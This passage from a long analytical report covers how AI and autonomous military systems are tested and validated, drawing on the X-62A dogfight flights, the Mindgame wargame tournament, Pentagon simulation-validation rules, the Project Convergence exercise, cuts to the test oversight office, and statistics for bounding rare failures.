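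The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period, according to DefenseScoop (2024). TWZ describes almost daily reprogramming. Rapid changes are useful in developmental testing because engineers can correct a problem while the aircraft and crew are still available, but they also mean that the 21 flights tested a changing system. If an agent misbehaved on the fourth flight and not on the fifth, the engineers may have fixed the fault, or the fifth flight may not have triggered it. An estimate of the final version's reliability could therefore count only the flights made after the last relevant change.

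The Air Force drew a larger conclusion in AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, which states that the flights proved it is possible to use "non-deterministic" AI safely in aerospace. Non-deterministic software may respond differently to the same situation, which makes it hard to approve under rules written for predictable autopilots. A few closely supervised flights can show that safe use is possible, but they provide very little evidence about rare failures.

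Safety pilots flew in the X-62A and could take over from the software. If a safety pilot never intervenes in an encounter, the software has at least stayed within limits that an experienced person could accept. If a pilot does intervene, the flight may end safely even though the software was about to fail. A count of flights without accidents therefore measures the software and its supervisors together. For an aircraft with nobody aboard, engineers need to know what the software would have done alone.

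The public accounts of the 2023 encounters give distances, speeds and lines of code, but no score, so outsiders cannot tell which side did better in the air. Banger's five simulated losses, by contrast, are on YouTube. The secrecy is understandable, since a detailed record could help an adversary find the agents' weaknesses. The X-62A flights confirmed that agents could fly a fighter and manoeuvre near another one, which is a considerable achievement. But without a published score, they should not be cited as proof that the AlphaDogfight result carried over to real aircraft.

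A published score would still need careful reading, because the crewed F-16 was flying in a planned test and its pilot was not trying to deceive or jam the X-62A as an enemy would. Demonstrations of autonomous combat manoeuvres continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* summary. Air Force News Service reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat that May. His flight showed that he trusted the aircraft and its crew, but one flight adds almost nothing to the test data.

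### What uncrewed combat aircraft add

In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot noted that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors, flown in contested environments, faced uncooperative adversaries or carried out any mission other than air-to-air combat. Flying the real aircraft had removed the uncertainty about the flight model, but the agents still had better information and easier opponents than they would in war.

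Follow-on programmes are meant to fill some of these gaps. DARPA plans to use its AIR programme to study several agents fighting together when they can see only part of the situation and when conditions differ from those they trained in. Another programme, VENOM, is intended to use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test aircraft, with the sensors and weapons systems that a future agent would have to use. The paper also introduces Tunnel, a simulator that researchers can easily modify to change an agent's task, inputs and permitted actions. They could use it to find out with little effort which of AlphaDogfight's generous conditions an agent depends on.

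Prototypes of the Air Force's first two collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in 2025. Both aircraft will need this software. Players in the Mitchell Institute's wargame used notional aircraft of this kind and had to assume that the autonomy would work. Their plans depended on the aircraft being able to lead an attack under jamming and recognise the right target. A first flight does not show whether an aircraft can do either, because it tests the airframe and basic controls.

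Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot, so testers need other ways to stop a flight that goes wrong, such as a radio command or an automatic limit on where the aircraft may go. A radio link that works reliably over a test range may fail under jamming, so a test that relies on it can't safely include some of the conditions that matter most. Engineers can reduce the problem by first flying the same software on the X-62A, with people aboard, while it imitates an uncrewed aircraft. According to AFRL, the X-62A can imitate the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone. This tests how the software controls that kind of aircraft, but not the drone's own sensors, computer or radio link.

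### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026, the US Marine Corps University announced "Mindgame", a tournament in which service members, defence civilians and contractors, and personnel from allied forces play a computer wargame against an AI that directs one side in a battle rather than flying an aircraft. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes the announcement's description of the event as a step towards "integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming". "Super Intelligence" is, according to Harper, the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and the term does not indicate how capable this software is.

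Players face the AI in two scenarios, a battle between two carrier strike groups and one involving a drone swarm. They use Command Professional Edition, an existing wargame program, and the company Strategy Robot supplies the AI opponent. According to the announcement, the opponent uses game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) to generate plans and revise them as the battle develops, rather than following a script. After a game, players can ask a large language model about their decisions and mistakes.

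MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* gives the tournament's scoring rules. Players may face the AI repeatedly, as long as software licences are available, and must finish at least five games in each of two scenarios. The organisers average each player's five best scores in each scenario, then combine the two averages. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared by early December.

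This scoring encourages players to practise, but it makes the final table a poor measure of skill. Suppose two equally good players have scores that vary randomly around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first plays five games, all of which count, and can expect a final score of 50. The second plays twenty games, of which only the best five count, and can expect a final score of about 62, even without improving.

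For the same reason, the table cannot show whether people are better than the AI. It leaves out every player's worst games, in which the AI presumably did best. To make that comparison, the organisers would need to publish the results of all games, including abandoned ones. Even then, the result would apply to a selected group, since applicants with experience of the Command games get preference. An experienced player may beat the AI through familiarity with the program's quirks, and a less experienced officer may lose because of trouble with the controls.

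Repeated play could show whether people can learn to beat the AI, which AlphaDogfight's five fights could not. If players lose their first few games and then start winning, they have probably found a weakness in the AI, especially if many of them win in the same way. If the AI really adapts to its opponents, that method should stop working. Organisers could check this by comparing each player's games in order. If Strategy Robot changes the software during the tournament, they would also have to record which version each person faced, or they could mistake a software update for adaptation during play.

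To learn whether the AI makes better decisions than a human opponent, the organisers would also need people to command its side in some games. Human and AI commanders should receive the same information about hidden forces and be able to give orders at the same rate. Otherwise the AI could win partly because it knew more precisely where everything was and could act faster, as Heron's agent may have done. The organisers could test the language-model review tool separately by giving it at first to only a random half of the players and comparing their later games with the other half's.

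None of this would test a drone swarm, because the drones' performance is an input, as it was in the Mitchell Institute's game. If the drones' assumed range or accuracy is too high, the AI may learn to rely on attacks that would fail at sea, and players who study its games may learn to do the same.

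## Checking a simulation against live tests

To find out whether the drones in a wargame like Mindgame fly farther than real ones, someone has to fly real drones and compare the distances, because playing more games won't reveal the error. The US military has a formal procedure for such comparisons that applies when a model's results replace part of a live operational test.

### What it means for a model to be valid

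The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes *validation*, which compares a model with the real world, from *verification*, which checks that the model works as its designers intended. *Accreditation* is an official's decision to accept the model for a specific use.

A model can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a simulation gives the example drone 40 minutes of battery life, and the code correctly uses up a fortieth of the charge every minute. The model passes verification. But if the real battery lasts 25 minutes in desert heat, the model fails validation for long desert missions. In Millennium Challenge 2002, by contrast, the models were badly linked, which is the kind of problem verification should catch.

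The faulty battery model may still be accurate enough for missions in mild weather. It may even be accurate enough for the desert if planners only want to compare two search routes that take ten minutes each. A claim that a simulation is "validated" therefore means little without a stated use and range of conditions.

Officials who accredited a model for an earlier purpose must accredit it again before it can support a different operational test. Testers can reuse the old evidence and concentrate on what has changed.

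### The procedure in the Pentagon's manual

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the binding rules for operational testing. They cover equations, simulators with people at the controls, and digital twins, which are computer models of a particular product that engineers update with data from it.

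Testers begin with the simulation's *intended use*. For the example drone, it might be to estimate what share of parked vehicles the drone finds by day over desert. They choose a result they can measure both in the simulation and in live flights. The guidebook advises against broad results such as overall mission success, because a few live missions give only a very uncertain estimate. The range at which the drone detects a vehicle is a better choice. They also list the conditions they will vary, and any they will hold constant that might affect the result.

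The military's operational test agency, which accredits the model, decides at the outset how far the model may differ from reality. If it waited for the results, it would be tempted to accept whatever difference appeared. The limit should reflect what matters in practice, because with enough trials a statistical test could detect even a trivial difference between a model and reality. In one of the guidebook's examples, a new missile counts as an improvement only if it lands at least 5 metres closer to the target on average. A gain of 1 metre is unimportant, even if a test could detect it.

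Testers next have to collect *live reference data* under the same conditions as the simulated runs and across as much of the drone's operating range as possible. They have to calculate beforehand how much they need. The data can come from the manufacturer's tests, exercises or combat. When live data is missing, testers may compare the model with expert opinion or with another model, though two models that agree may share the same mistake. The Department of Defense guidebook gives both kinds of comparison less authority than live data.

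Testers then compare the model with the live data across the conditions and estimate the *uncertainty*. Some of it is random and shrinks with more trials. The rest comes from constant errors or missing knowledge, which more trials don't fix. If a drone's camera is mounted one degree off, for example, a thousand flights will produce precise but wrong measurements. The guidebook's example of missing knowledge is a foreign weapon about which there is little intelligence.

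The manual requires numerical estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, even when there are no live data, but it allows rough ones. The guidebook is more cautious about uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and says that analysts usually have to express it as a range without probabilities. If nobody knows how well the drone would find vehicles under foreign camouflage, it is more honest to report "between 40 and 90 per cent" than "65 per cent".

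A model's limits matter most where it goes beyond the live data. Testers can check it there by varying the inputs, consulting experts, comparing it with a more detailed model or applying a well-established physical law. They must describe the model's limitations, and in some cases the lack of live data rules out accreditation. If they combine several accredited models, they must also check the connections, because models that work separately may make conflicting assumptions.

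Officials must normally accredit the model before the runs that will count. The reports must state the uncertainty, the assumptions and the live data used. But staff must protect any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, so the public may hear that a model passed without learning where it fails.

### A detector that scores 95 per cent in simulation and 70 per cent live

Suppose the example drone's detection software finds 95 per cent of vehicles in simulation but only 140 of 200, or 70 per cent, in live trials.

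In this example, the testers first compare the mix of conditions in the simulated and live trials. The mixes match, with a quarter of the trials in each of four conditions. If they differed, a model could be right about every condition and still give a very different total from the live tests. For instance, a detector that finds every vehicle in clear air and half of them in dust would score 95 per cent if nine trials in ten had clear air and the rest had dust, but 70 per cent if only four in ten had clear air.

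| Condition | Found in simulation | Found in live trials |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear air | 98% | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Open ground, dust | 97% | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Partly hidden, clear air | 93% | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Partly hidden, dust | 92% | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All conditions | 95% | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Nearly all of the gap between the simulation and the live tests comes from the dusty trials. In dust, the simulation predicted that the drone would find 94 or 95 vehicles in 100, and the drone found 47. In clear air, the simulation predicted about 95 or 96, and the drone found 93. Even if the simulation were exactly right about clear air, chance would produce a shortfall at least that large about one time in six.

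The cause may still be heat rather than dust. If the wind picks up every afternoon, the dusty trials are also the hottest, and the drone's computer may be overheating. The testers can separate the two effects by having a truck raise dust on cool mornings and by flying on hot, still afternoons.

They can also test the parts separately, as the Department of Defense manual suggests when live data is scarce. They run the images that the drone recorded in dust through the same detector on a laboratory computer. If the detector misses the same vehicles, the drone's computer is probably not at fault, and the simulated dust may be too thin. If it finds them, something is going wrong on board. For example, the processor may be slowing down in the heat and skipping images.

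Suppose the simulated dust is too thin, and the engineers thicken it until the simulation also finds 47 vehicles in 100. The model now matches all 200 live trials, but only because the engineers adjusted it to match. The manual forbids testers from validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it.

The rule makes sense because different models can fit the same data. In one version of the simulation, swirling dust hides each vehicle at random from moment to moment, so a second pass gives the drone another chance to find it. In another version, the dust hangs in place and hides the same vehicles throughout. Both versions give a 47 per cent chance of finding a vehicle in a single pass. For two passes, the first gives 72 per cent (1 − 0.53²) and the second still gives 47 per cent. A commander deciding whether to send the drone back needs to know which version is right, but the 200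 trials cannot show this because each had only one pass.

The engineers should therefore write down the tuned model's prediction, and the testers should then fly new trials, preferably with two passes and in another valley. If the prediction fails, the engineers can use the new data to improve the model, but they will then need further trials to validate it. Setting aside some of the original 200 trials before the tuning would cost less but would be a weaker check, because those trials share one week's weather and one valley's dust. Meanwhile, the test agency could accredit the model for clear air only, if the comparison there meets the limits the agency set in advance.

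### Why learning software is harder to validate

A detector trained on examples causes problems at several points in this procedure, the first being how to predict its performance in untested conditions. Engineers who have measured an aircraft's drag at two speeds can use physics to estimate it in between. They have no comparable law for a trained detector, which may find trucks at 800 and 1,200 metres but miss them at 1,000 because a low sun casts shadows unlike those in its training examples.

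The Department of Defense recommends automated searches for outliers and boundaries as one method of testing autonomous systems. Software looks for conditions in which a drone's behaviour changes abruptly, and testers can then concentrate live flights under those conditions. But a search run in simulation can miss a boundary that depends on a quirk of the real camera.

Small sensor errors can also change a decision. Suppose the detector reports a vehicle when its confidence reaches 0.80. A simulated image scores 0.81, and the real one, very slightly blurred, scores 0.79. The simulated drone circles back for another look while the real one flies on, and after that the two flights have little in common. In AlphaDogfight, rounding differences alone could change who won. Testers therefore can't assume that realistic images will lead to realistic decisions. They need a record of what the software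 perceived and chose at each step, which the department calls cognitive instrumentation.

Engineers also keep changing the software, as they did throughout the X-62A flights. If the manufacturer retrains the detector to cope with dust, it may get worse at finding partly hidden vehicles, and the 200 live trials will have tested only the old version. Testers can easily run the new version on the old recordings, but these contain only what the drone's camera captured on the route the old version took. If the new version would have turned left at the first truck, the recordings don't show what the camera would have captured next.

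The enemy may also cover vehicles with nets or put out heated decoys after learning how the drone searches. More trials against the same uncovered trucks won't reduce that uncertainty. The department recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, but they can only use tricks they think of. It also recommends runtime assurance, a separate safeguard that monitors the system in operation and steps in when the system leaves safe limits. A simple rule such as "never fire outside this area" is much easier to validate than the detector, though it won't stop the drone from attacking the wrong truck inside the area.

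CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and manufacturers common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of enemy threats. This would save each programme from building its own tools and make results easier to compare. But a mistake in a shared threat model would affect every programme that used it.

CNAS also wants contracts to require manufacturers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Otherwise, testers may mistake a trained detector for ordinary software and try it in too few conditions. The organisation recommends that programme offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, since a technical score may not reflect usefulness in the field. The detection rate in the example has this weakness. A detector could find 100 per cent of the trucks while also reporting every bush as a truck, so testers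 would need to count false alarms too.

### Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert

A large live exercise can reveal conditions that a model left out. From 20 to 29 July 2026, the US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. About 9,700 people took part, and troops tested roughly a hundred new technologies in a simulated war against Blackhorse, the opposing force based there.

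The Wall Street Journal published a critical account in October. Two summaries of it, 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026) in Chinese and Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* in Arabic, agree on the main points. The temperature approached 43°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas.

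A drone made by the defence company Anduril should have kept circling, but the heat forced it to land. Its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said that a gust of wind could drive it into a hillside. The drone also lost its signal behind mountain peaks. The crew of another drone, built by Theiss UAV Solutions, waited a long time for a battery to charge and then needed ten more minutes to take off. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of similar size in under a minute.

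Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said that it had previously tested the drone, a Bolt-M, in hot and cold conditions, but those tests evidently didn't reveal the problem. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), a first-hand report from the exercise, quotes Bennett as saying that "the longer you keep it around in the air, it's gonna overheat". A short test flight in hot weather may therefore not reproduce the problem. A model of the Bolt-M would need to represent how long it searches under a desert sun as well as the air temperature.

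Theiss said that its drone normally takes off within three minutes. It suggested that the soldiers might have lacked training, that another company's communications equipment might have failed, or that the batteries might have degraded, since the drones were more than three years old. DefenseScoop reports that the Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the exercise more realistic but made it harder for manufacturers to tell whether an operator had made a mistake or a drone had malfunctioned. The Army's evaluators matched soldiers' comments with computer logs, but they concentrated on the command network.

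The short flights also neither confirm nor disprove the Bolt-M's range, which Anduril lists as more than 12 miles. Bennett had flown it less than half that distance. According to 凤凰网, soldiers limited flights to half the drones' maximum endurance to save power and avoid losing them. DefenseScoop adds that they had to share the airspace with other aircraft and chose to fly more often over shorter distances. A swarm of five small drones once had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the same airspace, and the officials missed the demonstration.

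The drones' troubles also revealed little about AI because, by the Journal's account, soldiers flew them without full autonomy or any AI assistance. Minval, a Russian-language news site, nevertheless reported that American AI systems had proved unable to fight, a claim that does not appear in the longer Chinese summary. DefenseScoop did find some automation, including software that let one operator fly three drones at once.

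Some equipment performed well. A water-cooled drone called the Perimeter 8 worked day and night, and Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that a Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to jam it. One squadron commander said new data-sharing tools had cut by two-thirds the time he needed to plan a mission and brief his troops.

The official publicity was much more positive. The Army had invited journalists to see an AI-enabled battlefield. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) records its announcement on 29 July that its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control, was ready for wider use. But Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the network, called it "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) also reported that some parts might not go forward.

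Both accounts could be largely accurate, because the praise was mostly for the command network and the complaints were mostly about drones. But the heat affected servers and antennas too, and none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that their drones were on the network. The Army had also announced that the network was ready before its own evaluators had finished. In August, its test command was still working on its results and had none to share.

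In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026), officials described the exercise as "continued validation" of the network. They seem to have meant that soldiers would try out the network under realistic conditions. To validate a model in the manual's sense, engineers would have had to make a prediction, such as how long a Bolt-M could search at 43°C, and then compare it with the flights. They could still use the exercise's battery and temperature logs for a model they build or revise later, as long as they don't use all the data to tune it.

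The exercise, too, was only partly live. According to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, organisers connected the troops in the desert to people in simulators and to computer-generated forces.

### Test policy and the cuts to the test office

Testers can follow the manual only if they join a programme early enough to plan the comparison and can get the manufacturer's models. *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that Pentagon policy often fails to ensure this. The auditors looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins and related tools, and asking users for feedback throughout.

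GAO's auditors found some of the practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases. The practices were largely missing from the policies for the two kinds of programme that account for most weapons spending, and from the planning documents of the programmes the auditors examined. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

GAO based its assessment on policies rather than guidance, because guidance is generally optional. The 2025 guidebooks are guidance, so a programme manager can ignore their advice on dust trials or software updates without breaking a rule, unless the manual or another binding policy requires the same thing.

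On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees this work, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30, keep at most 15 military personnel and end its contractor support. In *After DOT&E*, which broadly favours the reform, Jones (2025) summarises the official reasons as efficiency, readiness and a return to the office's legal duties. He also reports that programme managers found the office slow and opaque and objected to demands for new tests late in development. He hopes the cuts will make room for continuous testing, in which the office would keep access to the raw data but no longer approve test plans in advance.

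Critics reply that independence was the office's purpose. Jones cites Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, who points out that Congress created the office in 1983 because the armed services' own tests had produced overly optimistic reports and missed serious flaws. An early case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that, according to Jones, mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft and fired at them. The Pentagon cancelled the gun soon after the office judged it ineffective.

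The evidence that the office caused serious delays is weak. Jones cites a 2015 GAO review, which found that the office had disagreements with fewer than 10 per cent of programmes between 2010 and 2014, and that these usually had modest effects on cost and schedule. He concedes that this supports those who call the cuts a false economy. In its 2025 report, GAO argues that programmes often blame testing for delays when the real cause is an unrealistic plan that testing exposes.

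The cuts are a particular problem for simulation. Under the 2024 manual, this office approves the modelling strategy of every programme on its oversight list, reviews the validation plans, independently analyses the results and decides on waivers. Jones says much of its modelling work went beyond its original legal duties, and Hegseth told it to drop functions the law does not require. If the office still oversaw more than 260 programmes, as it did at its peak, each civilian employee would have almost nine to cover instead of about two. They might still have time to confirm that each programme had filed a validation report, but probably not to recheck the report's comparisons condition by condition.

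In November 2025, Hegseth called for reducing test oversight further and modernizing test facilities. GAO had already sent its draft to the department, so it did not assess the new order's likely effects.

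## How many runs and scenarios a conclusion needs

Even a simulation that matches live tests gives only a sample of what a drone would do. Suppose the example drone completes 3,000 simulated engagements without firing on an outdated approval. Testers can use this result to calculate how often it might do so, but not to prove that it never will.

### What a clean record supports

If a drone fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which this chance is 5 per cent. For large *n*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, so after 3,000 clean runs it is one failure in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using 3/*n*, when there are more than 30 cases, to surgeons who were reporting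 no deaths or complications from new operations.

A few runs without an error are weak evidence that a system's error rate is low. If a drone correctly holds its fire on all twelve live flights, the exact one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of wrongful firing is still 22 per cent. A drone that fires wrongly on one flight in five would have a 7 per cent chance of passing all twelve.

Each failure increases the number of runs testers need to support the same bound of one in 1,000, to about 4,700 if one run fails and about 6,300 if two fail. Testers can't restart the count after a failure unless engineers have fixed the fault. A drone that fails once in 1,000 runs will produce a streak of 3,000 clean ones after about 19,000 runs on average, so a team that keeps restarting the count will eventually get that streak even if the drone hasn't improved.

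The bound also applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. Suppose all 3,000 runs took place in daylight, but one engagement in ten will happen at night. From these runs, testers can't rule out that the drone fails every time at night, so the upper bound for all engagements is about 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

Self-driving cars show how much testing is needed when accidents are rare. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND calculation that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

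The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, an engineer calls such assumptions "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that lacks enough evidence even under these ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. The engineer studies how far driving increases the confidence that developers already had from their other precautions. This is closer to how a weapons programme works, because developers check an armed drone's design before flying it.

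### Why the bound is a poor forecast

The upper bound is meant to be pessimistic, so planners who treat it as an estimate can overestimate the number of failures. With a bound of one in 1,000, they would predict ten wrong shots in 10,000 engagements. A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with prior beliefs about the failure rate. If the testers considered every failure rate equally likely before the 3,000 clean runs, they should now expect about three wrong shots in those 10,000 engagements. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, they should expect fewer than two.

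Both starting assumptions are supposed to be neutral, yet they give different forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using all the available information, such as results from similar systems, and warns that a deliberately conservative bound can lead to bad decisions later. The prior information may come from a programme office that is enthusiastic about the system, so testers should publish the assumption and show how the forecast changes under a more sceptical one.

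Bounds can also distort comparisons when they are set against observed rates. Suppose an old drone fails twice in 100 runs and a new one never fails in 100. A planner who compares the old drone's observed failure rate of 2 per cent with the new drone's upper bound of 3 per cent will prefer the old drone, although the new one did better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way.

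It also warns that multiplying upper bounds gives an overly pessimistic result. Suppose a wrong shot requires both a detector error and the failure of a separate safeguard, and each part passes all 300 of its tests. Each failure rate then has an upper bound of 1 per cent, and if the parts fail independently, multiplying the bounds gives one wrong shot in 10,000. But the two rates are unlikely both to be at their upper bounds. The 600 clean tests limit the *sum* of the rates to about 1 per cent, so their product is largest when each is half a per cent, which gives one wrong shot in 40,000.

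### Why repeats of one scenario add little

The calculations so far assume independent runs. But many simulations are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result, so running one scenario a thousand times gives no more information than running it once.

Other simulations randomly vary details such as gusts of wind and sensor noise, but each repeat has the same hills, road and enemy plan. If a hill blocks the radio link just as the operator replies in one repeat, it will probably do so in most of the others.

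Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means these runs are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 means they always end the same way. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. The table shows this number for 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.5, along with the rough upper bound on the failure rate if none of them fails.

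| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Worth this many independent runs | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

More computing time can't make up for a lack of scenarios. With ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, a million runs provide only about as much information as 20 independent runs. A report that gives the number of runs but not the number of scenarios leaves out the more important figure.

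Testers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, because every run ended the same way. They can estimate it from an earlier version of the software that sometimes failed, or from a measurement that varies even in safe runs, such as the number of seconds between the drone detecting that its approval had expired and the moment it would have fired.

Repeated runs are useful when the question is about a single scenario. If a commander wants to know how often the drone will lose its link in one valley, a thousand runs with different winds and traffic may answer that well. Applying the answer to valleys in general would be misleading.

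### Comparisons between a few games

Wargames are much slower to repeat than simulations, so researchers often compare small numbers of plays. Suppose a crisis game escalates in all three plays with a deadline and in none of the three without one. Even a difference this large could be due to chance.

If the deadline made no difference and three of the six games were going to escalate anyway, those three could be distributed between the two groups in 20 equally likely ways. In two of those ways, all three fall in the same group. Chance would therefore produce a split this extreme in 2 cases out of 20, a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, which is impossible to reach when comparing three games with three. League and Dawson had only a few plays of each version, so they were right to be cautious about causes.

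A *p*-value of 0.10 means that if the deadline had no effect, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a result at least this extreme. It is not the chance that the deadline has no effect, and it doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent. According to the Department of Defense's modelling guidebook, an ordinary test of this kind can reveal a difference, but proving agreement requires a separate *equivalence test*.

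If four games are played with a deadline and four without, and all of those with a deadline escalate but none of the others do, the *p*-value is 0.03. But real effects seldom produce such a perfect split. Even if a deadline raises the chance of escalation from 20 to 80 per cent, a huge effect, four games per group have only a 17 per cent chance of producing a significant result, compared with 81 per cent for twelve per group.

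A result from a single group also needs a range. If 20 of 21 games escalate, as in the most quoted figure from Payne's nuclear tournament, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 99.9 per cent. This calculation assumes the games are independent, but the same three models played all of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The interval applies only to games like those played, not to a crisis with different rules or goals.

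### Designed experiments

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by choosing the conditions carefully. Suppose they want to know how dust, low sun and jamming affect a drone's detector. They could compare four runs in easy conditions with four runs for each difficulty on its own, which would take 16 runs.

Alternatively, they could run each of the eight combinations once. Four of these runs have dust and four don't, and the same is true of low sun and jamming, so eight runs give a four-against-four comparison for every difficulty. These runs also include combinations that the first method never tries. For example, the detector may cope with dust and with low sun separately, but fail when the sun lights up the dust.

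Testers also run the combinations in random order, so that a gradual change, such as a battery wearing out, doesn't affect one condition more than another. If two operators take part, each should fly every combination, so that differences in skill don't look like effects of the weather. The Department of Defense's modelling guidebook calls this second technique *blocking*.

The guidebook illustrates the savings with a test of a laser that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles. The test has five factors, including the missile's type and distance. According to the guidebook, trying every combination would take 162 runs, but about 34 well-chosen runs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting each effect that matters. However, the settings it lists make only 48 combinations. The guidebook may have swapped the two-setting and three-setting factors, since four factors with three settings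 and one with two would make 162.

The 34 runs are enough to detect the effects of single factors and pairs of factors, but only if those effects are at least twice as large as the random variation between runs. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many runs. The analysis could also miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The drone's late shot may be such a failure, since the link has to drop, the approval arrive late and another vehicle take the first one's place.

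For deterministic simulations, the guidebook recommends *space-filling* designs, which spread runs across the range of conditions without repeating any. In a *Latin hypercube* of 100 runs, testers divide the range of each factor into 100 slices and use each slice once. If approvals can arrive up to ten minutes late, one run falls in each six-second slice of delay. The guidebook suggests at least ten runs per factor as a starting point, and more if the results change abruptly or some factors are categories, such as vehicle type.

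A hundred runs may show how ten factors affect the drone's usual performance, but they are far too few to rule out rare failures. If the drone fails in 1 per cent of conditions, a hundred runs under randomly chosen conditions have a 37 per cent chance of including no failures. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, so testers need another way to find rare failures.

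### Searching for failures

Testers can choose runs that are more likely to reveal problems. One way is to use boundary searches, which look for abrupt changes in a drone's behaviour. Another is *failure path testing*, in which testers feed the system invalid inputs, cut its network connection or overload its computer, and check whether it recovers safely. They might send the example drone two contradictory approvals, or one with a timestamp in the future.

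*System-theoretic process analysis* is a way to search for hazards without any runs. It starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. Analysts then ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The autonomy guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One of the issues was that it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the person and the software.

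A search concentrates on conditions in which a system fails, so the share of its runs that fail is not the system's failure rate in the field. Suppose a search program finds that a drone sometimes fires wrongly when an approval arrives more than eight minutes late and another vehicle has taken the first one's place. The program then tries many variations of those conditions, and 400 of its 1,000 runs end in a wrong shot. The drone's failure rate is not 40 per cent, even in those conditions, because the program kept returning to the variations that produced wrong shots.

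To estimate how often the drone will fail in the field, the testers need a random sample of runs within the dangerous conditions and an estimate of how often those conditions occur. The simulation can't supply that frequency, so it has to come from knowledge of real operations. If the drone fails in 10 per cent of the sampled runs and the conditions occur in one engagement in 2,000, they account for one wrong shot in 20,000 engagements. The testers then have to add any failures that occur under other conditions.

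An enemy that learns about the flaw could change that number by jamming the link and swapping the vehicles on purpose. If they manage this in half of all engagements, the drone will fire wrongly in 5 per cent of them. Engineers should therefore fix a failure that an enemy could trigger, even if it would hardly ever happen by accident.

A search that finds nothing is also difficult to interpret. Testers can't apply the 3/*n* rule to it, because the program didn't choose its runs at random and may have looked in the wrong places. They can check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many it finds. If it finds 18 of 20 but nothing in the real version, that is encouraging, at least for faults of the kinds they planted. When the search does find a failure, testers should replay it on the real equipment, since the cause may be a flaw in the simulator.

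### What a single game can reveal

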